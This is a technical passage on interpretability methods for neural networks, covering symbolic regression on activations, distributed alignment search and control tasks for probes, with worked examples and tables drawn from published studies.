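score = (ln(previous error) − ln(error)) / (complexity − previous complexity)

and "previous" means the next simpler formula on the list. The table shows part of a curve from Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, who used an older program called Eureqa. The data come from a network trained on particles that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r. Here r is the distance between two particles, Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical parts, and m₂ is the mass of one particle. The scores follow from the published errors.

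| Complexity | Formula | Mean absolute error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The rule selects the formula with 16 nodes. This formula has the right form because the horizontal part of a 1/r force is proportional to Δx/r². But the rule is only a heuristic. On the paper's list for a 1/r² force, it narrowly selects −142m₂Δy/r³, which has an error of 160, over a longer formula that includes Δx and has an error of 18.

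### From activations to a new target

To use symbolic regression in a probing study, a researcher can:

1. Reduce the activations to one number per input. This can be the output of a linear probe trained on a rough first target, or the leading direction of the activations, which is the weighted sum that varies most.
2. Fix the operators, the input variables and the maximum length.
3. Run the regression on the training data, with the known state variables as inputs and the number from step 1 as the quantity to fit.
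4. Choose a formula from the trade-off curve and drop any overall multiplier or added constant, since a linear probe can supply those itself.
5. Use the remaining formula as a new target, train a new probe on it, and compare its score with the first target's on fresh data.

In the earlier example of a network that stores squared distance, the best linear probe for the distance r outputs 0.1875 + 0.9375r². Symbolic regression on the labels would return r, but on the probe's output it returns this expression. A new probe for r² gets an R² of 1, compared with 0.94 for the probe for r.

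Real layers are harder to interpret. If a layer also stores r³ and √r, the probe can combine them into a close approximation of its label, r, and the regression will return r again. A formula recovered from a very accurate probe therefore mostly repeats the labels. Working with physical simulations, Internò and colleagues trained a linear probe on frozen activations, fitted a formula to its output and tested that formula on data outside the training distribution. If the probe learned its labels well, recovering the law behind them confirms that the layer contains the information, but gives little evidence about the form in which the layer stores it.

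A leading direction doesn't depend on labels, but it may mix several variables. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) give an example using the Lorenz equations, a simple model of chaotic motion in three variables. They hid the three variables in ten measurements and trained a network to compress these back to three numbers and predict how they change. The resulting formulas reproduced the two-lobed shape of the motion after a linear change of coordinates, but they were much longer than Lorenz's equations. A short law can become a long one when each coordinate mixes the original variables, so a search limited to short formulas may miss it.

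### Why a good fit is not evidence

Finding a good fit by chance is the smaller problem. Two binary operators, four unary operators, three variables and a generic constant can form about 4 × 10¹⁷ trees of up to 20 nodes. If K candidates are unrelated to the activations, the best R² on n independent points is at most about 2 ln K / n. When K is the number of trees, this is 0.08 for 1,000 points and below 0.001 for 100,000. Tuning the constants can raise R² a lot, especially constants inside sines, but the overfitting will show up on fresh data.

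A formula fitted to w·h has nearly the same problem as the rigged target w·h itself, and testing on fresh data won't expose it. If the formula has a squared correlation of 0.98 with w·h, then w·h, suitably rescaled, is already a linear probe that predicts the formula with an R² of 0.98. The new probe in step 5 is unlikely to do much worse, so a high score shows only that the search found a formula that closely matches w·h.

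Symbolic regression can find short formulas for random networks too. The random activation tanh(3I + 1) from the previous section is a six-node formula, and a search with tanh among its operators could recover it exactly. A short formula is therefore weak evidence when the search operators resemble the network's own, and a held-out parameterization test is more informative.

### Forces inside a graph network

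Cranmer and colleagues recovered known physical laws from inside networks they had designed to make this possible. They simulated groups of four or eight particles and trained graph networks to predict each particle's acceleration, without giving the networks the forces. In such a network, one component turns the properties of each pair of particles into a vector called a message. The network adds up the messages sent to a particle, and another component turns the sum into an acceleration.

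Cranmer and colleagues took the message components that varied most, one for each dimension of space, and tried to predict them from the true forces. They then ran symbolic regression on the leading component. The table covers simulations of charges, springs, 1/r forces and 1/r² forces, each in two and three dimensions. The L1 penalty pushes most message components to zero, and the KL penalty pushes them towards random noise.

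| Limit on the messages | R² from true forces | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| none (100 components) | 0.000–0.036 | 0 of 8 |
| only 2 or 3 components | 0.947–1.000 | 8 of 8 |
| L1 penalty | 0.977–1.000, but below 0.005 for charges | 6 of 8 |
| KL penalty | 0.185–0.883 | 4 of 8 |

The unrestricted networks predicted accelerations about as well as those with two or three components, so accurate predictions did not guarantee readable messages.

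A short argument shows why the restriction matters. Suppose a particle has fixed properties, its mass can be ignored, and g is the component that turns summed messages into accelerations. If messages e₁ and e₂ correspond to forces f₁ and f₂, a perfect network has g(e₁) = f₁, g(e₂) = f₂ and g(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = g(e₁) + g(e₂), so g is linear. If messages also have as many components as forces and g is invertible, each message is a linear transformation of the force. Training doesn't determine which transformation, because g can undo any invertible one.

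This explains the odd-looking formula for springs in two dimensions:

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

Apart from rounding and the small constant, it equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), a weighted sum of the two parts of the spring force. With 100 components, many different messages can produce the same force, so a single component can contain almost anything. But g is still linear, so a linear probe on all 100 components should predict the force for a particle of given mass. The near-zero R² values come from predicting two or three components from the forces, so they don't show that such a probe would fail.

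The design also makes the search much smaller. If a law consists of one function applied to the sum of another, and each has a billion candidates, searching for both together means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, while fitting them separately means considering only two billion candidates. When Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa on the raw data for six particles, they found nothing useful.

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network that starts with 100 message components and drops the ones that vary least during training. They recovered the right form for all eight messages tested, though some formulas lacked one direction or contained a stray constant. For the 1/r and 1/r² forces, the formulas also lacked the mass of the particle receiving the message. Dividing a force by that mass gives an acceleration, and the network can divide before or after it adds up the messages. In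 these cases, the search worked, but the claim that the messages encode forces was slightly wrong.

Ordinary transformers lack these restrictions. Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, after reducing each part's inputs to 32 leading directions and its outputs to eight. The reduction alone worsened the model's predictions nearly as much as replacing the parts with formulas did. The formulas took the 32 input directions as their variables, so they don't define targets in terms of the world. *Weights to Code* (2026) instead uses a specially built transformer whose arithmetic components each take only a few inputs, which makes them easier to describe with PySR.

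### Five laws of gravity from one network

Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression to test whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

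They then fine-tuned the network to output the strength of the force. The training data covered 9,000 systems with one planet and one sun, plus two labelled moments from each of 1,000 test systems. They ran PySR on the network's predictions for 1,000 random points from the test systems, and repeated this for five such samples, which they call galaxies. PySR could use addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and inverses, with at most 20 nodes. It returned these laws:

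| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues built an "oracle" that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted force from the two most similar training examples. The same regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the operators and the amount of data were adequate. A network trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses also failed to yield Newton's law. Its predictions gave a force proportional to m₁/e^r.

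Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, which I think goes too far. The samples were random draws from one test set and the fine-tuned network was the same each time, so its predictions followed a single function. The formulas more likely changed because no short formula fitted that function well, and PySR returned whichever poor approximation suited each sample.

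The experiment is also weak evidence about what the original activations contained, because fine-tuning changed the weights over 10,000 steps and the regression used the new outputs. Internò and colleagues avoid fine-tuning because they think it can corrupt what a network has already learned. In Liu and colleagues' frozen networks, linear probes could read force almost perfectly when the context was short. But a network could store force in a readable form and still fail to use it when learning a new task, and R-IB and D-IB are closer to measuring that use.

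### Refitting on separate slices

Even so, the experiment suggests a useful rule for probing: refit the formula on separate slices of the data and reject it if it changes. For a physical simulation, the test could go as follows:

1. Before the search, set aside several random slices and several that cover different conditions, such as different ranges of mass. Keep each trajectory in one slice.
2. Run the same search on every slice, with the same operators, maximum length and selection rule, using several random seeds.
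3. Evaluate all the winning formulas on one new set of inputs and compute the squared correlation between each pair. This ignores overall multipliers and added constants, as a linear probe does.
4. Reject the formula if the winners disagree by more than a margin fixed in advance.

Disagreement between random slices suggests that the search is unstable or that no allowed formula fits. If random slices agree but slices from different conditions don't, the formulas are probably local approximations. If the slices are too narrow, rival forms such as r and 1/r² will fit about equally well, and the search may return either by accident. It also helps to run the test on artificial data made from a known formula, which serves the same purpose as Vafa's oracle.

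Cranmer and colleagues ran a check of this kind on a cosmology problem, predicting how much excess matter surrounds a clump of dark matter. They removed the densest 20% of clumps, trained a new network and got a formula of the same form. On the removed clumps, the formula's average error was 0.089, against 0.142 for the network. Within the training data, the network was better, at 0.063 against 0.081. The formula's lower error on the removed clumps is good for cosmology, but it also means that the formula and the network disagree outside the training range, so the formula doesn't fully describe what the network computes.

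Passing the slice test doesn't make a formula meaningful. The random activation tanh(3I + 1) follows the same formula in every slice.

### Where the search goes wrong

The search space grows quickly as operators are added. Adding subtraction, division, logarithms and square roots to Vafa's operators would increase the number of possible 20-node trees about a thousandfold. PySR's *Tuning and Workflow Tips* recommends using as few operators as possible and forbidding nested sines and cosines, which otherwise appear often. It also warns that a search can seem to settle and then move to a new family of formulas, so the result may depend on when someone stops the search.

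Tan and colleagues' study of arithmetic in Llama-3.2-1B, another small language model, shows what extra flexibility can do. They fitted formulas to its answers when it multiplied two three-digit numbers, x₀ and x₁. The correct formula, x₀x₁, was on the trade-off curve, but the selection rule preferred

x₁(1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀) + x₀).

They interpret the extra term as a systematic error in the model's arithmetic. But for whole numbers, the sine varies almost randomly, and the fraction is large only when sin x₀ is close to 0.053, so the term could be fitting a few unusual answers. Choosing a formula from the trade-off curve by its error on fresh problems would help settle this.

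When inputs are correlated, the search can substitute one variable for another. On a circular orbit, for example, speed determines distance, so a formula in speed can fit exactly as well as one in distance. In the cosmology problem, Cranmer and colleagues ran a second search without masses, and it returned a similar formula with relative speed in place of mass. Its error was 0.120, close to the 0.121 of a formula that scientists had designed using mass. A researcher can reduce the problem by generating data in which the inputs vary independently. If that is impossible, the researcher should report all the variables that could replace one another.

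Formulas that look different can also be equivalent. In Vafa's fourth law, sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) is the same function as sin(r + 5.22 + 1/m₁), because adding full turns to an angle doesn't change its sine. Other formulas are equivalent only over a limited range. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, Patel and Wetzel (2024) looked for an energy proportional to v² + x² + x⁴/2, and one formula on their trade-off curve had e^(x²) in place of x² + x⁴/2. These two expressions agree up to the fourth power of x, apart from a constant, so only data with larger values of x can distinguish them.

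Patel and Wetzel assume that a neuron stores a concept g(x) after an unknown invertible transformation, so they search for a formula that changes in the same direction as the neuron when the inputs change, and ignore how fast it changes. Their method therefore can't distinguish r from r², since both increase in the same direction for positive distances. It can suggest which quantity a neuron tracks, but someone designing a linear probe still has to find its form, for instance with the Taylor probe. Patel and Wetzel list correct formulas for all 12 of their test problems, but they picked these from the trade-off curves by comparing them with the known answers.

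## Learning a rotation of the activations with distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the target variable fixed and learns a rotation of the activations, whereas symbolic regression and the Taylor probe adjust the target until a linear probe can predict it. The target in DAS is an intermediate variable in an algorithm that the network might be using, and the rotation should represent this variable in a few coordinates of its own. A rotation is good if changing those coordinates affects the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's output. This is a stronger requirement than being able to read the variable from the activations.

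### Swapping a variable between two inputs

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS and tested it on the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False. A natural algorithm computes whether the left pair matches (L) and whether the right pair matches (R), then checks whether L and R are equal.

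To test whether a network computes L on the way to its answer, the steps are:

1. Choose a layer and a number k of rotated coordinates for L.
2. Pick a base input and a source input, such as (A, B, C, C) and (D, D, E, F).
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base input if L had its value from the source. Here L becomes True and R stays True, so the answer is True, although both inputs are False by themselves.
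4. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each activation vector at the chosen layer by the same orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them.
5. Replace k of the base's new coordinates with the source's, undo the rotation, and run the remaining layers.
6. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is low if the network gives the answer from step 3 a high probability. Adjust the matrix by gradient descent to reduce the loss, leaving the network's own weights frozen.
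7. Repeat with many pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's.

A layer with two activations is enough to show why the rotation matters. Write True as +1 and False as −1, and suppose the layer holds

h₁ = (L + R)/√2

h₂ = (L − R)/√2

and the later layers answer True if |h₁| is greater than |h₂|. This network is always right. In the example, the base has activations (0, −√2) and the source has (0, √2). Copying h₁ from the source changes nothing, and copying h₂ only flips its sign, so the answer stays False. Across all 16 combinations of base and source values, copying either activation gives the algorithm's answer in only eight. But an orthogonal matrix can produce the coordinates y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = L and y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 = R. Copying y₁ turns the base's activations into (√2, 0), and the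 answer becomes True. This works for all 16 combinations, so the IIA rises from 50% to 100%.

When k is 1, the search learns a single direction, a. The swap changes the base's activations from h to h + (a·h′ − a·h)a, where h′ is the source's activations. A linear probe's weights also define a direction, so a researcher can rescale them to length 1 and use them in place of a. The probe is trained to predict labels correctly, whereas DAS is trained to find a direction whose swap changes the output.

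### Trying several algorithms

The variable stays fixed during one run of DAS, but a researcher can search over target variables by rerunning DAS with different algorithms. Geiger and colleagues tried three algorithms for hierarchical equality. One computes L and R, another computes only L before the final step, and the third just stores the first object. All three give the right answer to every input, so only the swaps can distinguish them. The table gives the best IIA for a network with 16 neurons in each of its three layers.

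| Algorithm's variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and R | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| L only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The third algorithm's failure is useful evidence that the search doesn't succeed with every target. Still, the comparison involved three algorithms, three layers, three values of k and three random starts, or 81 learned rotations for this network. The published scores are the best of the three starts and come from the training data. Each rotation also comes from a search over k(d − k) free parameters, where k is the number of dimensions chosen out of d. That is 64 parameters when k is 8 and d is 16, but 131,072 when k is 256 and d is 768, the size of a layer in the language model BERT.

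Geiger and colleagues also found that a subspace can have a perfect IIA for one variable while storing others. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. Their algorithm had a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and DAS found a subspace for it with an IIA of 100%. They then learned a second rotation inside that subspace that split it into parts for the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. The subspace stored the words, and copying both words also copies the relation between them. The same check on the subspace for L in hierarchical equality gave an IIA of about 50%, so that network did seem to store whether the pair matched.

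A poor choice of variable can make DAS fail for the same reason it makes a linear probe fail. If an Othello network stores whether each disc is mine or yours, and whose turn it is, no rotation produces a coordinate for a disc's colour. Copying the mine/yours value from another game gives the square the colour it had in that game only if the same player is to move in both.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

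A rotation is one kind of alignment map, which is an invertible function from the activations to coordinates that hold the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
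- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a coordinate for each variable in the right order and at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

In the proof, the activations identify the input, so the map can compute the algorithm's variables from them and put each in its own coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map must turn the new combination of coordinates back into activations. If no input produces that combination, the inverse map can send it to any unused activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts, and there are always enough of these. A perfect IIA then shows only that the map is powerful, so the general triviality objection applies to interventions as well as probes.

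Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned, using an invertible neural network in place of the rotation. On hierarchical equality, the IIA of rotations dropped sharply by the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but nonlinear maps had near-perfect IIA for L and R at every layer. When the network under study had random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% IIA on new test data.

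Another experiment used a language task in which a sentence names two people and one gives something to the other, as in "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, which was whether the giver is named first or second. Nonlinear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had a near-perfect IIA from the start. Rotations came close to that only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task. The theorem doesn't cover the random models, because they don't solve the task, so the problem also occurs in practice outside the cases the theorem covers.

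The maps sometimes failed. The IIA for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% even with a nonlinear map. With 1,000 training examples, the map reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1,280,000 it never exceeded 55%, even in training, so it could memorise a small set but not learn the complicated function that the proof describes. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the language task, the map for the random model failed. For the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the rotation did fairly well.

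"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" describes a problem in choosing which maps to allow. Someone who allows only rotations may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, while someone who allows more powerful maps may get a perfect score from a network that doesn't use the variable at all. The paper finds no principled place to draw the line and recommends deciding case by case. Restricting the map doesn't help much unless the researcher also limits how the variable can be defined, since a nonlinear definition can have the same effect as a nonlinear map.

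### What can go wrong with rotations

A rotation can't look up inputs or multiply activations, so it can't be the map in Sutter's proof. But a wide layer has many directions to choose from. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks with 16 input numbers, using the hierarchical equality task. DAS raised the IIA only once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. They concluded that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviours from random structure, but their results for the wide networks don't really support this.

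*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) measured this flexibility in trained language models. It used 29 grammatical tasks, such as continuing "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method had to find one direction in the activations along which copying the value from the source sentence switched the verb. The methods were trained on 400 examples per task and tested on 100 others, by measuring how far the swap moved the log odds towards the source's word. Because DAS can make a model produce arbitrary outputs, every method was also given a control task with an arbitrary mapping from inputs to outputs, and its score was adjusted for its performance on that task. The paper calls the adjusted score selectivity, an idea borrowed from control tasks for ordinary probes.

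| Model parameters | Effect, DAS | Effect, linear probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 70 million | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

Before the adjustment, DAS had 2.4 to 3.4 times the effect of the probe in every model. After it, the probe had the larger effect in every model with at least 160 million parameters. For these models, Arora and colleagues reported the better of two probes, which may have helped it a little. In the largest model, both methods used 400 examples to choose a direction in a space of 4,096 activations, but only DAS was trained to change the output, so only its training favored directions that happen to do so.

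Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that the median DAS score on CausalGym is two to three times the score from copying the source's entire activation vector, which involves no learning. To see how copying part of the vector can have a larger effect than copying all of it, let Δ be the difference between the source's and the base's activations, and let w be the gradient, which is how much the output changes per unit of each activation. For small changes, copying everything changes the output by w·Δ, while copying along one direction d of length 1 changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the other directions' combined effect is in the opposite direction. If w and Δ are 60° apart, the best direction has 1.5 times the effect of the whole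 vector, and at 80° it has 3.4 times.

Training with cross-entropy favours such directions because the loss keeps falling as the effect grows. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. The excess may not show up in IIA, which measures only whether the answer changed, not by how much.

### Dormant pathways

A swap can also succeed by a route that the network doesn't normally use, as Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Their simplest example has three neurons. One version of it, for an input x, is:

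h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is always x, and only h₃ contributes to it. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the base's activations to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying h₃ would give the same output, but this direction doesn't include h₃. Instead, it uses information from the first neuron, which can't affect the output, to change the second, which can but is normally 0. A linear probe wouldn't expose the problem, because it can read x perfectly along this direction.

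One check the paper proposes is to remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output and repeat the swap. Here that leaves h₂, which is 0 for both inputs, so the swap no longer changes the output. Copying just the first two neurons in full would also reveal the problem, because the output stays at 1. Copying the whole layer wouldn't be enough, since that also changes the output from 1 to 5.

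Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. Geiger co-wrote both papers. According to Sutter and colleagues, the reply argued that these illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the swaps, and that whether they count as illusions depends on one's definition of causality. In the three-neuron example, the direction works for controlling the output, but it is the wrong answer to how the network normally carries x to its output, which is what a search for the variable that a network uses is meant to find out.

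### How defenders of causal abstraction reply

Under causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, an algorithm explains a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept Sutter's theorem and still defend a minimal notion of implementation that allows any invertible map. Such a map specifies exactly how to intervene on the network to get the results the algorithm predicts. The three authors say that not every implementation in this sense is a good explanation.

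Their example is a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes L and, separately, the final answer F directly from all four objects, without ever computing R. But if True is +1 and False is −1, then F = L·R, so R = L·F, and a nonlinear map can recover R from L and F. The circuit therefore implements, in the minimal sense, the algorithm that computes L and R, although many people would say it solves the task differently. As with disc colour in Othello, where the algebra is the same, a rotation would not find R.

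They argue that a good explanation, unlike a bad one, predicts behaviour on new inputs. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by computing L and R, she should also solve it with arrows. If a map has little to do with how the network works, there is no reason to expect it to send a new kind of input to the right coordinates. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would handle unusual versions of a task. They know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, but they expect the right restriction on maps to vary between systems and tasks.

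The experiment with new names supports this reply, since the random model's map failed on them. The hierarchical equality task supports it less. Its objects are random vectors, so the test data contained objects absent from the map's training data, and the random network still got over 80%. Multi-layered reversible networks also learned near-perfect maps for L and R in Sutter's experiments, although Geiger, Harding and Icard say that even such networks couldn't learn the maps. Their claim is true of the algorithm that stores the first object. Testing on new inputs is therefore necessary but doesn't replace a comparison with a random network.

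### Choosing k, the test inputs and a null network

Standard DAS requires a manual search over k, the size of the subspace, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes. Boundless DAS, from Wu, Geiger and colleagues' *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k along with the rotation. This saves work but means that k is also fitted to the data. For a yes-or-no variable, it makes sense to start with k = 1 and use more dimensions only if they clearly raise the IIA on validation data. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers, compares k = 16, 22 and 32 after equal amounts of training, so that larger subspaces aren't also trained for longer.

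The choice of pairs determines whether a large k can score well without locating the variable. If k covers the whole layer, the swap turns the base into the source. In hierarchical equality that gives an IIA of only 50% for L, because it replaces R as well. If the two inputs differ only in the variable of interest, as in CausalGym, replacing everything gives the right answer whenever the model solves the task, so a right answer doesn't show where the variable is. Some pairs should therefore also differ in variables that the swap should leave unchanged. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes a variant, MDAS, whose training also rewards isolating one attribute from others. The IIA with no swap also needs checking as a baseline. It is 50% for L if L is True in half the inputs, but much higher if most pairs have the same value of L.

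Researchers should split the inputs before pairing them. A thousand inputs make 999,000 ordered pairs of different inputs, so splitting the pairs at random would put nearly every input in both the training and test data. *Beyond the Readout* avoids this by dividing the examples 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets and drawing pairs only within each set. For language tasks, another test set should contain new names and sentence templates, with the rotation and k left unchanged.

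An average IIA doesn't show which inputs the failures come from. A score of 90% might mean that a tenth of the swaps fail at random, or that the variable doesn't work at all for one kind of sentence. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) swaps every pair of sampled inputs in both directions, then groups together inputs for which nearly all the swaps work. The score at the best layer can also be unrepresentative. In one column of the results in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition in locating variables, DAS averaged 78 over layers and test sets but reached 100 at its best layer.

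The null network should have the same architecture as the real one, including its width, because wider random networks give DAS more dimensions to search. It should also go through the same search. If a researcher tried three algorithms, three layers and three values of k on the trained network, they should compare the best result with the best from the same 27 combinations on the random network, using the same number of random starts and scoring both on the new names and templates.

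## Controls that a searched target must beat

A control for a searched target, such as shuffled labels or a random network, has to repeat the whole search. The real network's score is the best from many candidate definitions, so a single control probe trained on the winning definition could score worse just because only one definition was tried.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 yes-or-no definitions of the target, all unrelated to the activations, on 400 independent test items. Each probe's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the best of the 20 averages 54.7%. The researcher then shuffles the winner's labels, trains a new probe and gets about 50%. This control is one of 21 equally useless probes and has a 1 in 21 chance of being the best of them, so the winner beats it 95% of the time. If the researcher instead shuffles the labels for all 20 definitions and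 takes the best result, the winner beats that only half the time.

A max-statistic permutation test makes this comparison many times over, and a fresh test set would also expose the useless winner. Neither helps if the family of definitions is too flexible. Suppose a layer has one activation that depends on a distance x, spread evenly between 1 and 10. In the trained network this activation is proportional to x². In a network with random weights, it happens to be close to 1/x. The researcher tries four targets and gets these R² values:

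| Target | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| x² | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| log x | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 1/x | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The search on the trained network selects x², which scores 1.00. The same search on the random network selects 1/x and also scores 1.00, so a perfect score is no evidence that training produced anything. Testing only x² on the random network would hide this, because x² scores 0.53 there.

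A person who found a definition by inspecting neurons can't repeat their search exactly, as a program can, because they already know the answer. The nearest substitute is to list the definitions they might have tried and test them all on the controls. A colleague could also search activations from real and random networks without knowing which are which.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known control for probes tests how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of revealing what the network had learned. Their main example was predicting the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The control task uses the same sentences and the same 45 tags:

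1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, with common tags more likely.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe to predict these tags, and test it on other sentences.

The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. It can do no better than chance on words that are missing from the training sentences. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are some of the results for ELMo's first layer:

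| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| the same with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 on the arbitrary one, so its small advantage on the real task could easily come from memorising words. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way to restrain probes, did not. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, so linear probes are not necessarily too weak to learn a task.

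A numerical target needs a different control. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, predicted the coordinates and populations of cities and countries from language models. They shuffled the target values, retrained the probe, repeated this ten times and reported

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (average error on the shuffled task).

Error reduction relative to a control probe is the same as R² if the error is squared error and the control probe learns to guess the mean. But a control probe that overfits does worse than guessing the mean, which makes the real probe look better. When linear probes on six models predicted the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction even though its error on the real task was the largest, because its control did very badly. R² is therefore worth reporting as well.

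Shuffling also measures memorisation only if the same items appear in training and testing, as words do in Hewitt and Liang's task. When Liétard and colleagues predicted whether two countries share a border, the controls scored between 49% and 52%, so selectivity was accuracy minus chance.

### What control accuracy measures

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the part-of-speech control on GPT-2 and on the same network with random weights. They used a linear probe, a two-layer probe and a prompting method, which adds 200 learned vectors before the input and reads the tag from the network's own next-word prediction.

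| Method | Network | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear probe | trained | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 |
| linear probe | random | 38.8% | 35.8% | 3.1 |
| two-layer probe | trained | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
| two-layer probe | random | 47.9% | 45.7% | 2.2 |
| prompting | trained | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 |
| prompting | random | 13.1% | 7.7% | 5.5 |

The two-layer probe's control accuracy fell by 24 points when the network changed, although the probe was just as powerful. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the activations. The two kinds of control led to different conclusions about which method to trust. Prompting had the lowest selectivity on the trained network, which suggests that it learns too much by itself, but on the random network it was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag.

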